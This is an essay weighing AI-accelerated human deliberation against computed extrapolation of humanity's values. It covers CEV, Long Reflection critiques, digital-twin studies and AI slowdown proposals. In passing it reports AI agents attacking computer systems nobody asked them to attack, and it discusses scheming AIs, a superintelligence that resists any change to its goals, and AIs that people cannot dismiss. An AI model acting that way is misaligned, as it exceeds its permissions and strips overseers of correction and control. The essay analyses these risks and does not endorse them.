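Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, has suggested dealing with path dependence by considering many possible histories of a Long Reflection together. The reflection in each history would be used to judge the others, and the combined judgments would determine how much weight each history gets. A history in which a misaligned AI took over, for instance, would lose its weight. This is circular, because judgments from a history should count for more if that history is trusted in the others, but circular rules can work. Search engines have long ranked web pages with a rule that counts a link for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly.

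Suppose that in such a vote, no history may vote for itself. A single fanatical history that no other history votes for then loses all its weight, which is the result Nesov wants. But suppose there are two fanatical histories that vote only for each other, and two reasonable ones that do the same. The rule is satisfied whether the fanatical pair or the reasonable pair has 90% of the weight. The starting weights therefore determine the outcome, and someone has to choose them.

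Open-mindedness makes the problem worse. If the reasonable histories give fanatical ones just 1% of their votes and get none back, the only weights that satisfy the rule give the fanatical histories all the weight. Designers could add further rules to prevent this, but they would then be deciding which histories were legitimate.

Carlsmith describes the same difficulty for one person. He argues that a person's approval of an idealization after going through it isn't enough to make it the right one, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

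A commenter under the essay proposes taking small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. They would start with changes they already trust, such as removing the danger of extinction, and the people living in that safer world would decide how to improve their reflection further. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. The approach keeps the people judging each change close to it, but each step has to wait for the one before. The commenter admits that it helps less once people have fixed the most obvious problems, and that even the early steps involve value judgments.

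### Finding values or making them

On one view, reflection discovers an answer that is already there, much as a surveyor measures a field to find its area. If a computer can get the right area from a satellite photograph, nobody needs to walk round the field. A correct prediction of where reflection leads would then be as good as the reflection, at least as far as the answer goes. (People who hadn't done the thinking might still be worse at applying the answer to cases it didn't mention.)

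On another view, going through the reflection is part of what makes the values a person's own. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that Anna would agree to marry Ben if they spent two more years together. A registrar can't marry them today based on that prediction, because Anna hasn't agreed. If moral commitments are like this, even a perfectly accurate prediction can't replace them.

People who don't believe in objective moral truth can also disagree about these views. Gloor thinks objective moral truth is unlikely, and in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* he describes two possibilities if it doesn't exist. There might be a unique fact about what a given person would conclude after open-minded reflection, so that person's values could be discovered. Or there might be no such fact until the person commits to something. He thinks the truth lies somewhere in between.

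He compares morality to athletic fitness. Someone who sets out to become as fit as possible will eventually learn that marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies. Studying fitness for longer won't settle which to become, but it will rule out many bad training plans. Similarly, someone might learn through further study that their view of population ethics rests on a factual mistake, and still have several defensible views to choose from.

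Carlsmith also thinks people have to create some of their values. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, and that what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. But if no standard makes one such choice better than another, it is hard to see why the choice isn't arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits that he doesn't have a worked-out answer. People do make important choices of this kind, such as which of two good careers to pursue, without thinking that they might as well toss a coin.

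### The sealed report

If you received an accurate report of what you would believe about right and wrong after fifty years of careful thought, should you act on it today?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you know further reflection would lead you to pursue some goal, you already have a reason to pursue it. Similarly, if you are about to drink something and discover that you wouldn't want to if you knew more, perhaps because it is poisoned, you have a reason to put it down now.

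The poison case is easy because you already want to stay alive and are only mistaken about what is in the glass. Other kinds of learning change what a person wants. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She can now accurately predict what she would believe after reading it, but she might reasonably see this as a reason not to read it. Carlsmith says that such forecasts "don't settle the question".

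On the discovery view, the report is evidence, and you can estimate how strong it is. Suppose you think your present answer to a yes-or-no moral question has a 60% chance of being right, and that your answer after fifty years would have an 80% chance. The report disagrees with you, so exactly one of you is right. If your errors are independent, the probability that your later self is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

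That is a good reason to change your mind, but not to rely entirely on the new answer. If you suspect that fifty years of thought often leads people astray, and so lower the 80% to 60%, the result is 50%, and the report shouldn't sway you either way. Someone who holds the ownership view could accept these calculations for factual questions but would deny that there is always a right answer for both selves to aim at.

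Path dependence complicates a forecast of what you would think after fifty years of reflection, because you could spend those years in many ways. If the forecast covered 1,000 possible histories and 970 of them agreed, it would be much more convincing than a forecast based on a single history. If they split 550 to 450, it would mostly show that the answer depended on luck. You also couldn't check the forecast by waiting, because it describes what you would have thought without reading it, and reading it puts you on a different path.

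The envelope would be more useful if it included the arguments that changed your mind. You might work through them in a year, find a mistake in one and accept the rest. That would be AI-accelerated deliberation with an unusually good adviser. If you couldn't follow the arguments even with help, you would have to decide whether to trust someone who started out as you but had become a stranger.

If a report of what you would conclude after reflection surprised you, it would be sensible to act on it in ways you could reverse, such as giving up meat for a year to see whether the reasons become clearer, but reckless to do something irreversible. An AI acting for humanity would also be using such reports about everyone else, so it would need legitimacy as well as accuracy.

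### An adviser and a chosen environment

People who are wary of prediction can still let AI do much of the work. They do the most themselves when AI only advises them by finding arguments and answering questions, while they weigh the arguments and decide.

Gloor's thinking environment, the comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, lets people delegate more. A visitor could have one copy of their younger self read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before LessWrong, and another read them afterwards, to find out whether the order matters. The copies could write up what they had learned. If an experience were too hard to put into words, the visitor could let a copy choose their values for them. At the end, whoever is in charge has to specify those values precisely for the AI.

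A person who reads the copies' write-ups and then decides for themselves is still reflecting, but one who lets a copy decide has delegated the reflection and may no longer be able to tell whether the copy has gained an insight or gone wrong. Gloor's essay describes an imaginary candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. A copy might experience that change as a moral discovery. A visitor to the retreat could also spend centuries in simulated pleasures and forget why they came, and outsiders might simulate the retreat in advance to find ways to influence the result.

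The retreat could produce different values even if nothing went wrong. In Gloor's version the outside world is on pause, so nobody is starving while the visitor thinks. Some people dedicate their lives to a cause because they feel desperate to solve an urgent problem. In the retreat they might never feel that desperation and choose gentler or more abstract goals. Whether they would be thinking more clearly or missing something important is itself a moral question.

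### Simulated citizens

AI could go further and simulate the people who deliberate. Leike (2023) suggested this in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* as a way of building towards CEV with language models. A model would learn from the deliberations of real groups of citizens, then simulate new groups deliberating on new questions. Leike wanted a system that people could build in the medium term, first for questions like whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke, and later for questions like which scientific research to pursue.

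Citizens simulated by language models could hold a thousand assemblies overnight, but we could infer from their verdicts what real citizens would conclude only if the models reproduced individual people well. Researchers have begun to test this with "digital twins", models meant to answer questions as a particular person would.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes to hiring algorithms. They built a digital twin of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked both the person and the twin new questions. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. They also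 measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the twin's answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everybody | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers would achieve most of the twins' score of 0.748. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins that knew only traits such as age, religion and political party, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which explains about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which made them roughly as useful for estimating public opinion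 as asking ten real people.

Results look better in a study described in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where researchers built twins from interviews and compared their accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On General Social Survey questions, the twins reached 83% of people's own consistency, or 86% with survey answers added, compared with 74% for twins based on demographics alone. On economic games, they reached only 66%. Peng and colleagues point out that the data behind such interview-based twins aren't public, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the test questions overlapped with what people had already said. Their own tests used entirely new studies, which is closer to what a simulated assembly would face.

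A model can also score well by guessing what most people would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, found that the models' answers mostly stayed close to the population average or to their own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. Newer models may do better. But all these tests compare the twins' answers with people's present ones, and predicting what someone would think after years of argument is harder.

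Two of the errors would be especially harmful in an extrapolation. First, twins vary less than real people do. Suppose 65% of people support some proposal, and the model gives each twin the answer it thinks most likely. Every twin might then support it, and the 35% minority would be missing from the results. CEV acts where people's wishes agree, so it would act on agreement that this error had created. Second, Peng and colleagues found that twins were too rational. An inaccurate copy that reasons more tidily than the real person could easily be mistaken for an idealized version of them.

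### Handing the decisions to reflective AIs

Simulated citizens are at least meant to stand in for particular people, whereas Bentham's Bulldog proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that do their own moral philosophy. The essay argues that such AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, but it sets demanding conditions for the hand-off. The AIs would need to do well on lower-stakes work, have stable preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions in question, be good at philosophy and be willing to keep revising their values. There should also be strong evidence that they aren't scheming.

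One alternative is to let AIs advise while people keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if the AIs are that much better at ethics, but Carlsen proved his ability by winning games, and ethics has no comparable test. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. But if philosophers can recognize good moral reasoning well enough to certify the AIs, they can probably also judge some of the AIs' conclusions, which makes a human veto seem less foolish. Patients can choose good surgeons without being able to judge each cut, but they can find out how many of a surgeon's earlier patients recovered, and philosophers would have no such record for the AIs.

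The essay also answers the objection that a hand-off would disenfranchise humanity. It argues that people already hand power to elected representatives. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and it isn't clear that anyone could dismiss a superintelligence. The essay further argues that most future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more beings than it protects. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which might satisfy many people who care mainly about life near Earth.

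To prevent a company or government from seizing power through its own AI, Bentham's Bulldog would require the leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan, while investigators checked for collusion. The essay also recommends a legal process for taking back control if the hand-off happens early. Bentham's Bulldog nonetheless doubts that human control is the safer default, since humans have locked in harmful institutions too. That is true, but people who wait can still hand over power later, whereas people who hand it over and regret it need the AIs' cooperation to take it back.

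If there are moral facts, the AIs would use their power to follow them. If not, they would act like a parliament whose seats matched the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, half the seats go to the total view of population ethics, 30% to the view that what matters is how existing people fare, and 20% to critical-level views. To allot the seats, the AIs would have to predict humanity's reflection. So without moral facts, the hand-off includes an extrapolation much like CEV, with the same problem of path dependence. The AIs would also decide whether moral facts exist.

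### Where deliberation turns into extrapolation

AI-accelerated deliberation becomes extrapolation once people are no longer able or willing to reject the result for reasons they understand. The point at which this happens can vary.

| Arrangement | What people still do | When it becomes extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | Weigh the arguments and decide | When they approve whatever it recommends |
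| Gloor's thinking environment | Choose the experiments and judge the results | When a copy decides for reasons the original can't follow |
| Simulated citizens | Choose the questions and review the verdicts | When the verdicts take effect without a real review |
| Hand-off to reflective AIs | Choose and test the AIs | When people can't understand the decisions well enough to object, or can't take back control |
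| One-shot extrapolation | Choose the procedure | From the start |

The word "could" covers both power and understanding. Carlsmith imagines an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which he says is a little like happiness, though he can't explain the appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies. He can refuse the mirrors because he doesn't understand them, but by that rule he would refuse every idea that was beyond him, good or bad, so he has no objection to this one in particular.

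Carlsmith finds it easier to trust advisers who haven't gone so far. He pictures a civilization of ghostly copies of himself that explore whatever ideas they like and report back. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to them. As they became stranger, he would find it harder to tell whether they had gone wrong, and deferring to them would be less like discovering his values and more like choosing new ones.

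Whether people would reject a flawed conclusion is harder to judge, because people who approve everything may have examined each conclusion carefully or may have stopped looking. Airports sometimes test luggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons to see whether they notice. A deliberation could similarly include some conclusions with known flaws. On disputed questions, where nobody can be sure which conclusions are flawed, an AI could argue for a proposal to one group and against it to another. If 90% of both groups agreed with what they heard, their agreement would be very weak evidence about the proposal's merits.

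CEV could still leave deliberation to people if it only proposed emergency measures that they understood and could refuse. Conversely, people could hand their deliberation over to an AI adviser without deciding to. They might check its first hundred recommendations carefully, find them all good and stop checking.

The faster an AI produces moral conclusions, the more likely people are to approve conclusions they haven't examined. Suppose it produces ten a day and each takes an hour to understand. Someone with one free hour a week could examine only one in seventy. If that person approved the other 69 as well, those conclusions would in effect be the AI's extrapolation of the person's values, not the result of the person's own deliberation.

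## Whether speed should decide between the two routes

People who favour computing humanity's values can argue that there is no time for anything else, but every step of that argument is open to doubt, starting with the deadline. They might say that somebody will have to fix the values of a very powerful AI by some date, that extrapolation can finish by then but human deliberation can't, and that a computed answer is better than none. If all of that is true, the other objections to extrapolation hardly matter.

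### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because it now helps build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He also wanted more time for public deliberation.

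The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. None of the three had signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks researchers couldn't have used a slowdown well then, because the models were too weak to teach them much about the dangers. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai makes the related complaint that the name "AI pause" leaves out how long to pause and what for.

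Amodei's later proposals involve much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he outlined possible legislation that would set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. At first, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait.

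The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much such measures would delay AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the longer wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and the 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are uncertain, but even five months is less time than Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent on its meetings about abortion.

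Some critics want to go much further. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown just to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and would pause AI research while trying to negotiate an international deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Governments may not accept even Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

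An extra year or two might be enough for a few national debates about how to use AI, but Ord had centuries of deliberation in mind. If superintelligence arrives roughly on the industry's schedule, people won't have settled their deepest moral disagreements by then.

### What has to be ready by then

The AI would need some instructions on its first day, but not a complete moral theory. It would have to leave people alive and let them correct it, which almost everyone already agrees on. The disputed questions of population ethics can wait much longer.

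Rivalry can make some decisions more urgent. If one country started sending out probes to claim other galaxies, the rest couldn't spend a century discussing how the galaxies should be used before responding. They would quickly need a rule about claims and a way to enforce it, but they could agree on these without settling that question.

Choosing final values would have a real deadline if the first superintelligence resisted every later change to its goals. That is a good reason not to build such a machine, but it doesn't justify giving it values computed in a hurry, since nobody could correct those either. If somebody is going to build it regardless, computed values might still be better than whatever the makers would otherwise choose. The argument from urgency is most convincing in this case, but the makers would have to be too reckless to wait yet careful enough to do the extrapolation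 properly.

Extrapolation might miss the deadline too. Nobody can yet model even one person's moral thinking accurately, and if a serious attempt at CEV takes five years, a team with two years left can't complete one. The team could save time by skipping checks and public approval, but people could also speed up deliberation by skipping its slow steps. AI that could design and check an extrapolation in months would speed up much of the work of deliberation as well. Extrapolation might still be ready first, but that would help only if people were willing to act on an answer they hadn't absorbed.

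A computed answer can also be worse than none. Cederborg found that one version of CEV would have rewarded people for wanting to create a hell, and most people would prefer an empty universe to a hell. People who lack a computed answer could still live by provisional rules, as people always have, without first settling their ultimate values.

### What delay costs

Another argument for haste comes from the size of the universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying colonization of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay would lose over 10¹³ potential lives. If people lived as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible seems to have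 an overwhelming reason to hurry.

Bostrom concluded instead that such a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. Even a slight change in the chance that humanity ever colonizes the supercluster therefore matters more than when it does so. He calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the opportunity lasts a billion years and shrinks at a steady rate, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it.

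The same reasoning supports taking time to choose values, if locking in bad ones counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 could be such a catastrophe, judged by later values. Ord's upper limit of millions of years rests on similar reasoning. On the billion-year assumption, a 10,000-year reflection would take up 0.001% of humanity's future. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disastrous choice by more than 0.001 percentage points and added no other danger.

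The more serious problem is that humanity could die out while waiting. To have a 90% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, humanity would need to reduce its yearly risk of extinction to about one in 100,000. That is why Ord's strategy puts safety before reflection.

Speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, where our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Extinction is then bad because it harms those people, as does dying of old age shortly before someone finds a cure. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence could have saved them all, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths among existing people, on average, as a 0.75% chance of extinction. A one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would then justify a delay of about 16 months, instead of 10 million years.

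Bostrom explored this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. When he posted the paper on a web forum, he added that he had set aside the impersonal question of how to minimize existential risk, and that choosing the best timeline overall would also mean considering other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he reaches 65, called the paper's position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

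The people who control AI may also be in more of a hurry than humanity should be. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

None of this shows that people need their final values soon. Curing cancer, for example, doesn't require settling population ethics. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that supporters of a pause describe a world where people keep applying the AI of, say, 2031 to medicine and manufacturing but restrict anything more advanced. If that AI were enough to cure cancer, as the commenter imagines, a pause would harm people alive today much less.

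### Hanson's attack on the Long Reflection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long delay would do great harm. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that many ordinary changes are practically irreversible. Small choices in the same direction add up, and after a few decades they are extremely hard to undo. A country that has built its cities around cars, for instance, could rebuild them in principle but almost certainly won't. Preventing all such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

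Hanson also worries that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever. He quotes Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

Ord replies that only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would have to wait, and this answers much of the objection. Some of those steps might become safe enough to take long before the reflection ended. Hanson himself accepts that change might be slowed in a few areas for limited times.

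They would still disagree about how long those times could be. To prevent a small group from keeping a ban on superintelligence forever, governments could make the ban expire unless they renewed it. But if a ban had a 90% chance of being renewed every ten years, it would last a century on average and have less than one chance in 30,000 of lasting a thousand years. Ord's preferred timescale therefore requires either an extremely stable consensus or something like the powerful institutions that Hanson fears.

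Irreversible choices are also hard to identify. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested allowing any change that people could reverse in principle. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible if cost doesn't matter. Somebody therefore has to decide how costly a reversal must be before a choice has to wait. Another commenter gave the example of ageing. It seems unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid, for thousands of years, anything that lets people live past 120 while humanity decides whether it wants an ageless society.

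### A model of waiting

A simple model can show how the danger of waiting compares with the danger of deciding too early. All its numbers are illustrative. Let h be the yearly risk of a disaster that ends the process, and e(T) the chance that people choose badly if they decide after T years of deliberation. Suppose that e(T) starts at 50% and falls towards 10%:

e(T) = 0.1 + 0.4 × exp(−0.1T)

The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving for T years multiplied by the chance of then choosing well:

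exp(−hT) × (1 − e(T))

The first year of deliberation reduces the chance of error by 3.8 percentage points, but the 38th reduces it by less than a tenth of a point. People should stop deliberating and make the decision once another year would add as much danger as it removes. The last column of the table assumes that an extrapolation would be ready after one year.

| Yearly risk (h) | Best time to decide | Chance of error by then | Chance of a good outcome | Extrapolation is better if its chance of error is below |
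|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 11% | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 16 years | 18% | 70% | 29% |
| 5% | 3 years | 40% | 52% | 45% |

When the yearly risk is 0.1%, extrapolation has to be nearly as accurate as 38 years of deliberation. When it is 5%, extrapolation only has to be slightly better than deliberation that stops after one year, which has a 46% chance of error. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose extrapolation only in a very dangerous world. (If the risk is above 8% a year, people in this model shouldn't deliberate at all.)

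Overestimating or underestimating the risk can greatly reduce the chance of a good outcome. If people think the risk is 5% when it is 0.1%, and so decide after three years, their chance is 60%, compared with 86% if they had waited 38 years. If they think the risk is 0.1% when it is 5%, and so wait 38 years, their chance is 13%, compared with 52% if they had decided after three.

But people in a dangerous world have options besides computing an answer early. Cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 1% would raise deliberation's chance of a good outcome from 52% to 70%. To match that at a 5% risk, extrapolation would need a chance of error below about 27%. If AI helped deliberation reduce errors ten times faster, its chance of a good outcome at a 5% risk would rise to 77%, and extrapolation would need a chance of error below 19% to compete. A tenfold speed-up is a generous assumption, given the limits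 on human attention and institutions.

The model also assumes that the risk never changes. Suppose it is 5% a year for five years, while people deal with the immediate dangers, and 0.1% a year afterwards. The best time to decide is then after 38 years, as before, with a 67% chance of a good outcome, compared with 52% for deciding after three years. Ord hopes that the risk will fall in this way. But hurrying to build the extrapolating machine could instead increase the risk of disaster, which the faster route was meant to avoid.

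This comparison also simplifies by treating all bad outcomes as equally bad. At a yearly risk of 5%, an extrapolation with a 40% chance of error scores 0.57, which beats deliberation's 0.52. If one in twenty of the extrapolation's errors created a future so bad that it scored −10, its score would fall to 0.38. Deliberation would still score 0.52 if its own mistakes scored zero. Nobody knows which route is more likely to produce such a future. Many people taking part in a deliberation might notice one coming, but they could also be swept up in a fanatical movement that a well-designed extrapolation would exclude.

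The model leaves out legitimacy and the people who die during the wait. It also treats an extrapolation's chance of error as known, although there is no record of finished reflections to measure it against. A team under pressure to decide would be tempted to choose an estimate just below the maximum the model allows. Most importantly, the model allows only one, irreversible choice. If people can correct a decision later, they can act early and keep thinking.

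### Quick rules and slow choices

People could combine the two routes and decide each question at its own pace, depending on how much harm a delay would do and how easily they could undo a mistake.

| Decision | What ten years' delay could cost | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against engineered plagues | Possibly billions of lives | Yes |
| Making AI accept correction | Control over later decisions | Yes |
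| Treatments that stop ageing | Hundreds of millions of lives | Only partly |
| Claiming other galaxies | About a hundred-millionth of the future | Probably not |

People should adopt the first two quickly, and the last can wait a long time if rivals agree to leave the galaxies alone. The timing is harder to decide for treatments for ageing, because both delay and haste could do harm. If people lived much longer, new generations would replace old ones more slowly, so a society might allow the treatments but limit how long anyone could hold high office.

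A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes that, as a general rule, people in the early period should not pursue any set of values too hard. They would begin with changes that hardly anyone considers wrong, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change and replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes just as good, though the commenter isn't sure everyone would accept the last one. These changes need very little moral theory, and a society that stopped there for a century would still be much better off than people are today.

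Provisional rules can still become permanent if the people who benefit from them grow too powerful to remove. An expiry date gives some protection, but only if someone outside the arrangement can enforce it.

People could use extrapolation as a source of advice. Several teams could build extrapolations independently and publish their predictions, along with the arguments that the modelled people found convincing. If the predictions agreed with one another but not with public opinion, people would have a good reason to look for an argument they had missed or a mistake that the teams shared. A wrong extrapolation would do little harm as long as people examined its arguments before acting on them.

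Governments could also keep an extrapolation of humanity's values in reserve for emergencies. Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what they think the patient would want, and ask when the patient wakes up. An AI could similarly act on humanity's predicted wishes when there was no time for a vote, choose only measures that could be undone, and stop once people had decided for themselves. This is close to Yudkowsky's hope that CEV would give humanity a breathing space. But whoever could declare an emergency would have great power, so the law would have to define emergencies narrowly in advance.

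MacAskill's idea of viatopia allows for all these arrangements. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means "by way of this place", because a viatopia is a stage on the way to that future. People in a viatopia wouldn't need to know what the best future looks like, and the definition doesn't specify how long they would reflect. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out that a society in a Long Reflection might be too insecure to count as a viatopia.

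People probably couldn't tell that they were on track for a near-best future without knowing what that future is. They could look for encouraging signs, such as a low risk of catastrophe, room for unpopular moral views, and a record of correcting mistakes, but none of these would prove that they were on track. Viatopia also can't help with the earliest deadlines, because it comes after superintelligence, and by then somebody will already have decided whether the first superintelligent AI accepts correction.
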